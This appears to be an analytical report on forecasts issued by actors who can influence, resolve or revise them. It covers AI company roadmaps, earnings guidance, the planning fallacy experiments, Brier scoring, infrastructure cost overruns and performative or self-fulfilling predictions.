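# Forecasts made by the actors who control whether they come true

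## What sets these forecasts apart

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, the company reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal, and explained what it meant by a research intern.

One organisation defined this milestone, worked towards it and graded it. The usual methods for judging forecasters are designed for people like meteorologists, who can neither make it rain nor decide afterwards whether it did. But forecasts by people who can influence the outcome are very common. A listed company tells investors what it will earn next quarter. A student names the day the thesis will be finished. Someone opens a prediction market (a market where people trade on whether an event will happen) about their own plans, and later decides which side gets paid. All of these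 forecasters build up track records, but it is hard to know what those records are evidence of.

### Four powers

A forecaster may know things that the audience does not. A finance director, for example, sees the order book weeks before investors do, which is why people listen to a company's forecasts of its own earnings. Private knowledge tends to make forecasts better, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company believes the number it announces.

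Forecasters can have a separate power to influence the event. They often influence it through their own work, as when a student stays up for a week to finish by the predicted date. They can also influence it through other people. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of heavy traffic that leads drivers to change their routes. A prediction is performative when announcing it changes the probability of the event in this way.

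Somebody then has to decide whether the forecast came true. That decision is the resolution, and whoever makes it is the adjudicator. Resolving a rainfall forecast takes little judgment, but a phrase like "research intern" gives the adjudicator latitude, because the resolution depends largely on which tasks count and how much human help is allowed.

Finally, a forecaster may have the right to move the date, change the number or redefine a word after publication. Revising is often an honest response to new information. It distorts the record only when graders use the revised version in place of the original. A vague forecast therefore deserves both a strict grade, based on its original wording and date, and a lenient grade that allows later definitions and partial success.

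The table gives the typical case for five kinds of forecast. The entries are rough judgments, and individual cases will differ.

| | Private knowledge | Influence on the event | Right to resolve | Right to revise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather forecast | Little | None | No; instruments record the rain | Yes, but each version keeps its time stamp |
| Earnings guidance | Much | Much | Partly; the company draws up the accounts and auditors check them | Yes, in public |
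| Student's own deadline | Some | Nearly total | Yes, if nobody else is waiting for the work | Yes |
| Market resolved by its creator | Varies | Varies; large if the question is about the creator's plans | Yes | Partly; the creator can clarify the wording |
| AI company's roadmap | Much | Much, but research can fail | Usually | Yes |

(In the market row the powers belong to the creator. The price is the traders' forecast, although the creator may be one of the traders.)

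The entries matter more in combination than individually. A forecaster who can influence the outcome but not resolve the forecast has to do what was forecast to be right. One who can also resolve the forecast can get the same record by declaring the thing done.

### Forecast, target, intention and commitment

Suppose a software company says "we will ship in June" but ships in July. Whether anything went wrong depends on what kind of statement the company made.

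Suppose a company says it will release its software in June, and the release comes in July. The statement may have been a forecast, a claim about what is going to happen. The company should then have evidence for it, such as how long earlier releases took and how many bugs remain, and the July release counts against the claim. It may have been a target, a result the company was trying to reach. A manager can sensibly set a June target while privately giving it one chance in three, because the date motivates people. If the statement was an intention, the company had decided on June, but it changed its mind or something got in the way. If it was a commitment, a public statement that others may rely on, a customer who dropped an old supplier in May has a grievance, however reasonable June looked at the time.

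A statement that something will happen in June could be a forecast, a commitment or a target, and the wording doesn't show which. This ambiguity helps the speaker, who can let a sales audience hear a commitment in May and explain in July that June was only a target. OpenAI has presented its dates in more than one way. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We may totally fail at this goal", which is how people talk about targets. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company states an "internal belief" about what "may" be the case by its March 2028 date. That is closer to a forecast, but it gives no probability, and a claim that something may happen is very hard to get wrong.

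People easily confuse forecasts with intentions. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine a marathon that allocates places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place, and people like you who get one have an 80% chance of running. You cannot treat the two uncertainties alike, because you decide whether to run but not whether you get a place. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, they distinguish an estimate of one's own behaviour, which rests on evidence that something is likely, from an expression of intention, which rests on reasons why it would be good to make it happen. They argue that the difficulty of marathons should still affect your thinking, by helping you decide whether the race is worth the trouble and how hard to train. They also concede that the 20% failure rate can stop you from *knowing* that you will run, even when your decision to run is a good one.

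The opposite mistake is to forecast when one ought to decide. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who says he will gamble away a windfall, agrees that there are better uses for the money, and insists that he is merely predicting. He may well be right, but he is also avoiding a decision that is his to make. A company that gave itself a 60% chance of keeping its own promise could be criticized for the same reason.

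Some philosophers go further and deny that an agent can usefully assign probabilities to an act while still deciding on it. The main defenders of this view, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, tie probability to betting, so that giving an event a probability of 45% means thinking 90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 200 if it happens. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with an agent who mildly prefers B to A but would switch to A for any net gain above 4. She should buy a ticket on A that costs 10 and pays 15, which nets 5, and refuse one that costs 4 and pays 6, which nets 2, although the ratio of price to payout is the same. Her bets therefore don't follow a fixed ratio from which a probability could be derived. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone who prefers a to b should pay anything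 up to the full prize for a ticket on a, since she can buy it and then do a. That implies that a has a probability of one, in which case b was never a real option and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Rabinowicz replies that someone can want to do two things together without wanting to do each of them. For example, a driver behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but not want to accelerate if there is any doubt about swerving. He concludes that betting is a bad measure of belief in these cases, but that the agent can still have the belief. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, because these beliefs are so close to the causes of the acts that they create their own evidence. Alan Hájek rejects the no-probabilities view in *Deliberation Welcomes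 Prediction* (2016), finding it odd that onlookers may assign a probability to your choice while you, with better evidence, may not. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that your probability is suspended because you are the one updating it. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they argue that much of the dispute is over words such as "belief" and "intention".

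The dispute hardly matters for most dated announcements. Levi allows an agent to predict its own *later* choices just as it would predict a stranger's, and a company that names a June date in January is predicting months of later choices by many people. The dispute matters more when the board is deciding whether to release tomorrow, because asking the board for a probability then is close to asking it for the decision.

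### Bias, calibration and the Brier score

Bias is the average of result minus forecast. A company whose last three products came out two, four and six weeks after the announced dates has a bias of four weeks. A company that was five weeks early once and five weeks late once has a bias of zero, even though both of its forecasts were off by five weeks.

For forecasts with probabilities the first check is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and frequency. Claims held at 70% should come true about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, goes further and grades every forecast separately. If *f* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty is (*f* − *y*)². Lower is better. (Boeken and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

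Take ten milestones, of which seven come true:

- A forecaster who put 70% on each of them is calibrated. The penalty is 0.09 for each of the seven hits and 0.49 for each of the three misses, which averages 0.21.
- A forecaster who put 90% on each is overconfident. The penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the average is 0.25.
- A forecaster who put 100% on five that all happened, and 40% on the other five, of which two happened, averages 0.12.

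The first and third forecasters are equally well calibrated. The third scores better because she could tell the safe milestones from the doubtful ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

The same arithmetic shows why people trust the Brier score to keep forecasters honest. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and any other departure from 70% also raises it. A reward formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. However, the result assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event, a condition that Boeken and colleagues note McCarthy stated in a 1956 paper. The weather forecaster meets this condition, unlike the company, the student and the AI developer.

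The score also takes *y* as given, as if nobody had a stake in how it came to be recorded.

### Separating the parts of a record

The breakdown below is original to this report. It splits a forecaster's recorded error into parts that the powers described above affect differently.

Let *B* be the private expectation, what the forecaster believes will happen. Let *s* be the shading, the amount by which the announcement departs from that belief because the difference pays. The announced forecast is then

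F = B + s

On the other side, let *Y* be what happened and *m* the adjustment that somebody makes to it in measuring or grading. The graded result is

R = Y + m

Subtracting one from the other gives the recorded error:

R − F = (Y − B) + m − s

Only the bracket, *Y* − *B*, measures how well the forecaster foresaw events. *Y* includes the real effects of any extra effort or cost-cutting that the forecast set off. Outcome management, which means changing either the result or its measurement to fit the forecast, can therefore affect *Y* when the firm changes its business and *m* when it changes its accounts. *F* also needs a date, because the error will almost always look small if the firm revised its forecast two weeks before the end of the quarter.

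Now take a firm that expects to earn 1.04 dollars a share. It announces 1.00, leaving itself some room, as companies with conservative guidance do. The quarter goes badly and it truly earns 0.98, but a generous accounting estimate lets it report 1.00. Here *s* is −0.04 and *m* is +0.02, so

R − F = (0.98 − 1.04) + 0.02 − (−0.04) = 0

The recorded error is zero because the company's reported earnings match its published forecast, but the earnings it really expected were six cents too high. It had published a forecast four cents below that expectation, and it made up the other two cents through its accounting.

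The formula also works for yes-or-no milestones, with *B* and *F* as probabilities and *Y* and *R* as 0 or 1. Suppose a developer privately gives a milestone a 50% chance but announces 70%. The milestone is missed under its original wording, but the developer counts it as met under a later definition, so *Y* is 0, *m* is 1 and *R* is 1. The Brier penalty is 0.09 on the lenient reading and 0.49 on the strict one. Announcing the honest 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25 on either reading, so the choice of reading changes the score more than the shading does.

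Several quite different firms can have the same spotless record. Each of these announces 1.00 dollars a share and reports 1.00:

| Source of the good record | B | s | F | Y | m | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Effort | 0.96 | +0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Caution | 1.04 | −0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lenient grading | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | +0.04 | 1.00 |

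In the effort row, management announced more than it expected, and the staff then worked harder than management had foreseen. Shareholders may like that firm best of the four, but its management was still wrong about its own business by four cents. A good record can come from skill, effort, caution or lenient grading. Outsiders normally see only *F* and *R*, which are identical in all four rows, so they need other evidence to tell the firms apart, either a measurement of *Y* by someone with no stake in it or a record of *B* made before the announcement.

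## Why people misjudge their own plans

Psychologists approximate the private expectation, *B*, by asking people when they expect to finish something, then record when they do. The volunteers gain nothing from an optimistic answer, so they should shade their answers little. The gap between the answer and the outcome should then be mostly honest error, *Y* − *B*, which is positive when someone finishes later than she really expected.

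### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even though they have missed many schedules before. They called this the planning fallacy. It is odder than optimism because people know their own record and still believe their new estimates.

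Kahneman and Tversky traced planners' errors to the kind of evidence planners use. Someone estimating the sales of a new novel can think about the author, the style and the plot, or she can look up how novels usually sell. Planners mostly think through the steps of their own project, which Kahneman and Tversky called the internal approach. The external approach is to ask how long such projects usually take. Most writers now call these the inside view and the outside view.

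The inside view can give a date that is too early even when every judgment in it is sensible. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. If there are ten such conditions, each independent and 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. But a planner who goes through them one at a time will find nothing to worry about. Planners add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely enough, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

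### What students predicted and when they finished

Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran the classic experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They first telephoned 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for a best estimate of the submission date, and for the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

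| Question | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date | Average size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 22.6 days |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% | 28.2 days |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% | 23.2 days |

More than half the students missed the date they had predicted if everything went wrong. The averages in days also understate how long the group took, because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

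Nearly all the error on the best estimates was in one direction. The average size of the error was 22.6 days and the average lateness was 21.6, so finishing early can account for only about half a day. (If late days average *L* across the group and early days average *E*, then *L* + *E* = 22.6 and *L* − *E* = 21.6.)

The predictions were still informative, since students who named later dates generally did finish later (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). Asking for a worst-case date removed most of the bias, but the errors were just as large because many students finished well before that date.

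Buehler and his colleagues tested whether students who predict early finishes are only naming a date they hope for, or trying to look good. They had 104 students each describe a piece of academic work and some other job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The researchers told half of them that they would compare the predictions with the results, and this made no difference. By the students' own reports, the academic work took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and the other jobs took 9.2 against 5.0. On average the students were 74% certain of finishing the academic work by the date they predicted, but 37% of them did. If everyone had said 74%, the average Brier penalty would have been 0.37, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

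The researchers recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. On the 67 audible tapes, 71% of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done. One student planned to start on Tuesday, do as much as possible and finish the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% of the thoughts were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems in the past. These students were 84% certain of their predictions, but 44% of them finished on time.

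The tapes can't have captured everything that shaped the students' predictions, which followed their deadlines very closely even though they rarely mentioned the deadlines aloud. When someone reminded the students of past failures, they also attributed their own late work to more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's.

In another experiment, researchers tried to get students to base their predictions on past experience. The students predicted when they would finish an hour-long computer tutorial due in one or two weeks, and the computer secretly recorded when they did. Those who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments were about as optimistic as a control group. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and write a plausible story in which that happened. On average, this group predicted 7.0 days and took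 7.0 days, but their individual predictions were no more accurate. They were off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the control group. The bias disappeared from the average because enough students now overestimated their time to offset those who underestimated it.

Buehler and colleagues also gave 123 other students information about someone doing the tutorial and asked them to predict when that person would finish. The people doing the work had underestimated the time, predicting 5.5 days and taking 6.8, while the observers overestimated it, predicting 8.5. Almost half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, which hardly any of the people doing the work had done for themselves, and observers thought of obstacles more often. Even so, the observers were no more accurate. Their errors averaged 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people doing the work, though the difference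 was not statistically significant.

Observers can also be too optimistic about how long other people will take. In an experiment by Pamela Hinds, cited in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008), people underestimated how long novices would need to finish a task, and the most experienced predictors were the furthest off.

### Wishes and intentions

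Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes contributes to the planning fallacy, but held that people often underestimate even when doing so hurts them. In 1997, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald tested the role of wishes by asking taxpayers when they would finish their returns. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that people expecting a refund finished 12 days later than they had predicted, while people expecting to owe money finished only four days later than predicted. The two groups filed at almost the same time, so the difference was mainly in their predictions. People who get refunds may also differ in other ways from people who don't.

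The same researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they could assign the incentives at random. Volunteers did two practice anagrams and then predicted their time on a third. Without any prize they predicted 6.3 minutes and took 6.4. With a prize for finishing quickly, they predicted about 4.1 minutes and took 5.4. With a second prize for predicting accurately on top of the first, they predicted about 5.8 and took 5.5. (Brunnermeier and colleagues read the figures for the prize groups off a chart.)

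The speed prize rewarded people for finishing early, not for predicting that they would, so they had no reason to give predictions they didn't believe. The prize therefore seems to have made them believe they would finish sooner. It also made them faster, but by much less than they expected.

The accuracy result is the less certain of the two. MacDonald's master's thesis, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), reports two similar anagram experiments. In the first, a prize for accuracy made the optimistic bias worse, largely because people took longer over the puzzle. The second experiment did not replicate that result, although a prize for speed again led people to predict shorter times and finish sooner.

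Brunnermeier and colleagues explain these patterns with a model in which some optimism does more good than harm. Someone has an unpleasant job to do in two periods. The first part needs 10 hours and the second will need 10 hours on average. Working *w* hours in one period feels as bad as *w*²/2, so an even split is best. But she also dreads the work she expects to do later, and she dreads it less if she believes the second part will be short. A little optimism does almost no harm, because a schedule close to the even split is nearly as good. If past work no longer affects how she feels, she is best off overall believing that the second part will take 3⅓ hours. She then expects 13⅓ hours of work in total, does half of that (6⅔ hours) in the first period, and leaves herself 13⅓ hours, on average, for the second.

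The model predicts that people will be more optimistic when they are paid for speed and less optimistic when they are paid for accuracy. It also predicts that people paid for accuracy will finish sooner, but the anagram solvers didn't. The economists tested the model on experiments others had already published, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new results would have been.

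Koehler and Poon (2006) explain misjudged plans without appealing to wishful thinking. They argue that people predict their own behaviour from the strength of their intentions and adjust too little for everything else. In one experiment, they asked people how likely they were to complete a later web survey for a student's project. Telling some of them that their help was crucial, not merely useful, strengthened their intentions and raised their predictions but had little effect on whether they took part. A reminder just before the survey hardly changed predictions but substantially raised participation. People asked for a forecast answer with an intention, which resembles the confusion that Marušić and Schwenkler describe.

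Thinking about obstacles doesn't seem to help people judge their plans much better. Interviewers stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store and asked how likely they were to finish their project within 30 days. Among the 130 they reached again, the average prediction was 92%, and 75% had finished. Shoppers who had first rated the likely obstacles gave much the same predictions as the others.

### Memory, length and selection

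Contrary to the usual explanation, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) argued that people do consult the past, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. In a later test of this idea, people who had never folded a paper rabbit predicted that folding three would take 20 minutes, but it took them 11. Others folded three first and then guessed that it had taken 10 minutes, when it had taken 13.5. (All four figures are medians.) After some practice, people also underestimated how long three more rabbits would take. This shift from overestimating to underestimating with experience is hard to explain if people ignore experience.

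If faulty memory causes these misjudgments, correcting it should make predictions more accurate. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long an earlier, similar task had taken them, and the students' predictions improved.

Memory explains students' predictions about the computer tutorial less well. They remembered finishing assignments about a day before the deadline. They finished the tutorial several days before its deadline, but had predicted they would finish even earlier. Relying on their memories would have made their predictions too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. The memory account is about how many hours work takes, but the date a student finishes a thesis also depends on everything else that happens while they are writing it.

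People also tend to overestimate how long very short tasks take. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people overestimated tasks of under two minutes and underestimated longer ones. Guesses that drift towards the length of a typical task would produce this pattern even if wishes and plans had no effect. But task length cannot explain why a prize for speed changed people's predictions about the same kind of anagram.

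A fourth possible explanation is selection, which can produce overruns even when nobody is biased. Suppose five teams propose projects that will each cost 100, and their honest estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10. If the board picks the cheapest proposal, the winning estimate will average about 88, so the project will cost about 12 more than its budget on average. Selection can't explain the students' errors, because the researchers counted everybody's predictions, but it could explain many of the overruns in organisations, where people mostly see the plans that won.

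### Large projects

Well-known construction disasters are weak evidence about the usual planning error, because they are famous for being extreme. Buehler and colleagues give the example of the Sydney Opera House, which was supposed to open in 1963 and cost 7 million dollars. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost 102 million.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, with Holm and Buhl, compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. Adjusted for inflation, the average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate over the 70 years studied.

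Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, distinguish two causes of low cost estimates: planners may be deluded and believe the estimates, or they may knowingly understate the cost to get the project approved. If a project with a published estimate of 100 costs 128, the recorded error is 28 in both cases. Deluded planners believed the cost would be 100 and did not shade the estimate (*B* = 100, *s* = 0), while deceptive planners may have believed it would be 128 and shaded the estimate down by 28 (*B* = 128, *s* = −28).

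The 2002 paper's argument for deception is weaker than it looks. It assumes that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink with experience, but the thesis students' mistakes were almost all on one side, although the students had nothing to gain from them. Experience doesn't reliably correct such mistakes either. In a class survey by Buehler and his colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. Selection also pushes errors to one side. Testimony is better evidence of deception than the pattern of overruns, and the American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people working on transit projects who described pressure to revise their forecasts.

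Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, object that Flyvbjerg measures cost overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build, when much of the design is still open. Later additions to the project then count as estimating errors, and measuring from the contract price gives much smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reply that people rely on the estimate when they decide to build. Their baseline is the right one for judging whether decision-makers had good information, but it is a poorer measure of how well the estimators understood the project, because the project may have changed substantially by the time it is finished.

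The sample is also weak because it includes only projects for which the researchers could get data. They thought this probably made overruns look smaller than is typical, because well-run projects keep better records, but that is hard to check.

### Managers forecasting in confidence

A manager answering a confidential survey isn't trying to get a project approved or impress investors. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and academic economists run one such survey, the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Executives give five possible growth rates for their firm's sales over the next year, from lowest to highest, and assign a probability to each. The answers show both what executives expect and how sure they are.

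Barrero (2022), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, compared managers' forecasts of their own firms' sales growth with what happened. Managers were much too certain, since sales growth varied far more than their probabilities implied, but they were not too optimistic on average. They also extrapolated, forecasting too much growth after good news and too little after bad.

Someone can be unbiased and overconfident at once. In an invented example, a manager expects 4% growth every year and is nearly sure that it will be between 0% and 8%. Growth is 18% in half the years and −10% in the other half. Her average error is zero, but growth falls outside her range every year.

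One plausible reason managers avoid the optimism that students show is that they see their sales figures all the time, which corrects their memories as feedback did for Roy and colleagues' students. Sales growth is also less like a plan than a thesis is, since it depends on what customers decide. And the comparison may hide some optimism, because it includes only firms that still answer the survey a year later, which leaves out those that collapse.

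People's excessive certainty about their forecasts does not seem to come from controlling the outcome. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked finance executives for ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the return on the US stock market, which none of them controls. The actual return fell within those ranges 36% of the time.

### When control helps

*Wishful Thinking* (2009), a review of research on whether desire makes people optimistic, leaves out events that people partly control. When people have some control, they can assume that they will take strong steps to get the outcome they want, and this raises separate questions about effort and commitment. For a small job, the assumption is often correct. Anagram solvers who were offered no prize, for example, had just done two similar puzzles and needed nothing from anyone else, and their average prediction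 was off by a few seconds.

People predict less accurately when a job is longer and less of it is settled. The average error on the computer tutorial was 1.1 days when it was due in a week and 2.7 days when it was due in two. The hardware-store shoppers, who had already bought their supplies, overestimated their chances of finishing by 17 percentage points. In a companion telephone survey, people named a project or leisure activity they had not yet started. They gave themselves a 67% chance of completing it within three months, but only 31% did.

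An outside deadline can be a better guide to when people will finish than their own plans. In the experiment with academic work and household jobs, students with deadlines for their academic work expected on average to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0, and the work was due in 12.9. A prediction based only on the due date would have been off by about two days on average, while the students' own predictions were off by about five. The students controlled when they sat down to work, and they planned as if nothing else would take up that time.

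## How announcing a forecast changes the outcome

When a company announces a release date, its engineers, suppliers, customers, investors and rivals may hear it, and any of them can make the date easier or harder to meet. The thesis students, by contrast, told a researcher when they would finish, and nobody else changed their plans because of it.

Announcing a forecast may make the forecaster work harder, because missing a public date is embarrassing. Anthropic, for example, has described its public goals as a "forcing function". A date also lets people inside an organisation make compatible plans without talking to each other. If everyone expects a June release, the support team hires for June and the engineers drop features that won't be ready by then. A supplier who believes a sales forecast may add a production line, and investors may provide the money needed for the predicted growth.

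Announcing a product can hurt a company if a rival hurries its own product out, or help if a rival gives up on the market. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied software that came out much later than announced and found signs that some companies had deliberately announced early to keep competitors away.

A forecaster's honest private expectation has to account for all of these effects. A manager may think a project has a 50% chance of finishing by June if she says nothing and a 60% chance if she announces the date. She isn't exaggerating when she announces 60%, because that is the chance she expects once the date is public.

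### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Banks lend out much of the money deposited with them, so even a healthy one cannot repay everybody at once. Some depositors queue to withdraw their savings, which frightens others into doing the same, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that the prophet will cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the beginning.

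A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", and most people now call it self-defeating. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, after which cases don't rise. The forecast was useful, but it looks wrong if it is simply compared with the outcome.

Real banks have usually been harder to destroy with a rumour than Merton's. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to find 3,984 runs on American banks in newspapers from 1863 to 1934. More than half of the runs ended without the bank failing. Newspapers blamed 53 runs on national banks on misinformation or confusion rather than the condition of the bank or the economy. Only 11% of those runs, or about six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed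 were weak or fraudulent. Sound banks survived by, for example, borrowing from other banks, getting their owners to put in more money, or temporarily suspending withdrawals. With so few failures, the 11% figure is rough, but it suggests that a prediction is most likely to fulfil itself when the outcome was already in doubt.

### When a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct economic forecasts are impossible because people react to them. When a forecaster publishes a number, their reactions make it wrong. If she adjusts the number to allow for their reaction, they react to the new number, and so on without end.

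Even when announcing a forecast changes the outcome, a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954).

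Suppose that announcing a probability *p* makes the true chance of success

q(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Overstatement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | −30 |
| 30% | 45% | −15 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 |

A correct forecast must satisfy *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, and the only solution is 0.6. This is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after people react to it. A company that announces 90% raises its chances, but only to 75%. If it knows this, its private expectation *B* is 0.75 and its shading *s* is 0.15.

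If the true chance changes without jumps as the announcement moves from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere, even if the reaction isn't a straight line. This is because the true chance can't be lower than an announcement of 0 or higher than an announcement of 1. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this with a square. A pencil line from its left side to its right side has to touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper.

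In the example, a forecaster could also find the answer by adjusting her forecast repeatedly. Starting from 30%, she would go to 45%, then 52.5%, then about 56%, approaching 60%. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on this kind of convergence, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. If the true chance were 1 − *p*, a forecaster starting at 80% would switch between 80% and 20% forever. But 50% would still be a correct forecast, and she could find it by solving *p* = 1 − *p*.

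To solve the equation, though, the forecaster has to know how people will react to her forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much they will believe her, so a correct forecast can exist even when no forecaster can find it.

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once announced. Suppose a company announces its chance of beating a rival to market. If it announces less than 50%, the rival relaxes and the company's true chance is 80%. If it announces 50% or more, the rival puts everyone on the project and the company's chance is 20%. Any announcement below 50% is therefore too low, and any other is too high.

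*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics, such as Richard Henshel, who doubt that social reactions are continuous and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. In many cases, though, the forecaster's own uncertainty removes the jump. Suppose she knows that the rival will react at some threshold between 40% and 60%, with every threshold in that range equally likely. If she announces 50%, there is an even chance that the rival reacts, so her estimate of success is halfway between 80% and 20%, or 50%, which matches her announcement. However, continuity in one simple relationship doesn't guarantee that a correct forecast exists for a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

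A forecaster who knows that the threshold is exactly 50% can still look calibrated by randomising her announcement. If she announces 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half, she succeeds in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. When both forecasts are rounded to 50%, they match her overall success rate. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that randomised forecasts can achieve calibration in general, even when reactions to them change abruptly, but that these calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

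When people react to a forecast in certain ways, several different forecasts can each be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's example, the newspaper would be right if it published 10%, 60% or 90%. Publishing 90% instead of 10% would therefore raise the probability of a run from 10% to 90%, though either forecast would be accurate.

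### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can test whether a prediction changes the forecaster's own effort by asking only some people to make one. Steven Sherman did this in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes one of his experiments. Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of these, 49% predicted that they would, and 31% agreed when the request came. Among people who had made no prediction, 4% agreed. The predictions were 18 percentage points too high, but they would have been 45 points too high if predicting had not changed what people did.

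Greenwald and colleagues telephoned students the evening before the 1984 presidential election. All 32 students they asked for a prediction said they would vote. The researchers couldn't check whether a few of them did, but 87% of the rest voted, compared with 62% of the students who made no prediction. That difference was barely significant, and a similar experiment on registering to vote found no significant effect. *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (Smith, Gerber and Orlich, 2003) reports a larger repeat of the voting experiment, which found no effect.

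Larger collections of evidence also give smaller estimates than Sherman's. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for unpublished studies. An effect of 0.24 would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. The effect was smaller outside the laboratory, for difficult behaviour, and when more time passed between the question and the behaviour. All three conditions usually apply to companies' milestones.

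*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials on health and found an average effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 52%. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which had about 59,000 participants, the average was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These trials are better evidence than the small early experiments. However, many of them asked about attitudes and intentions, and Wood and colleagues had found larger effects when people predicted what they would do.

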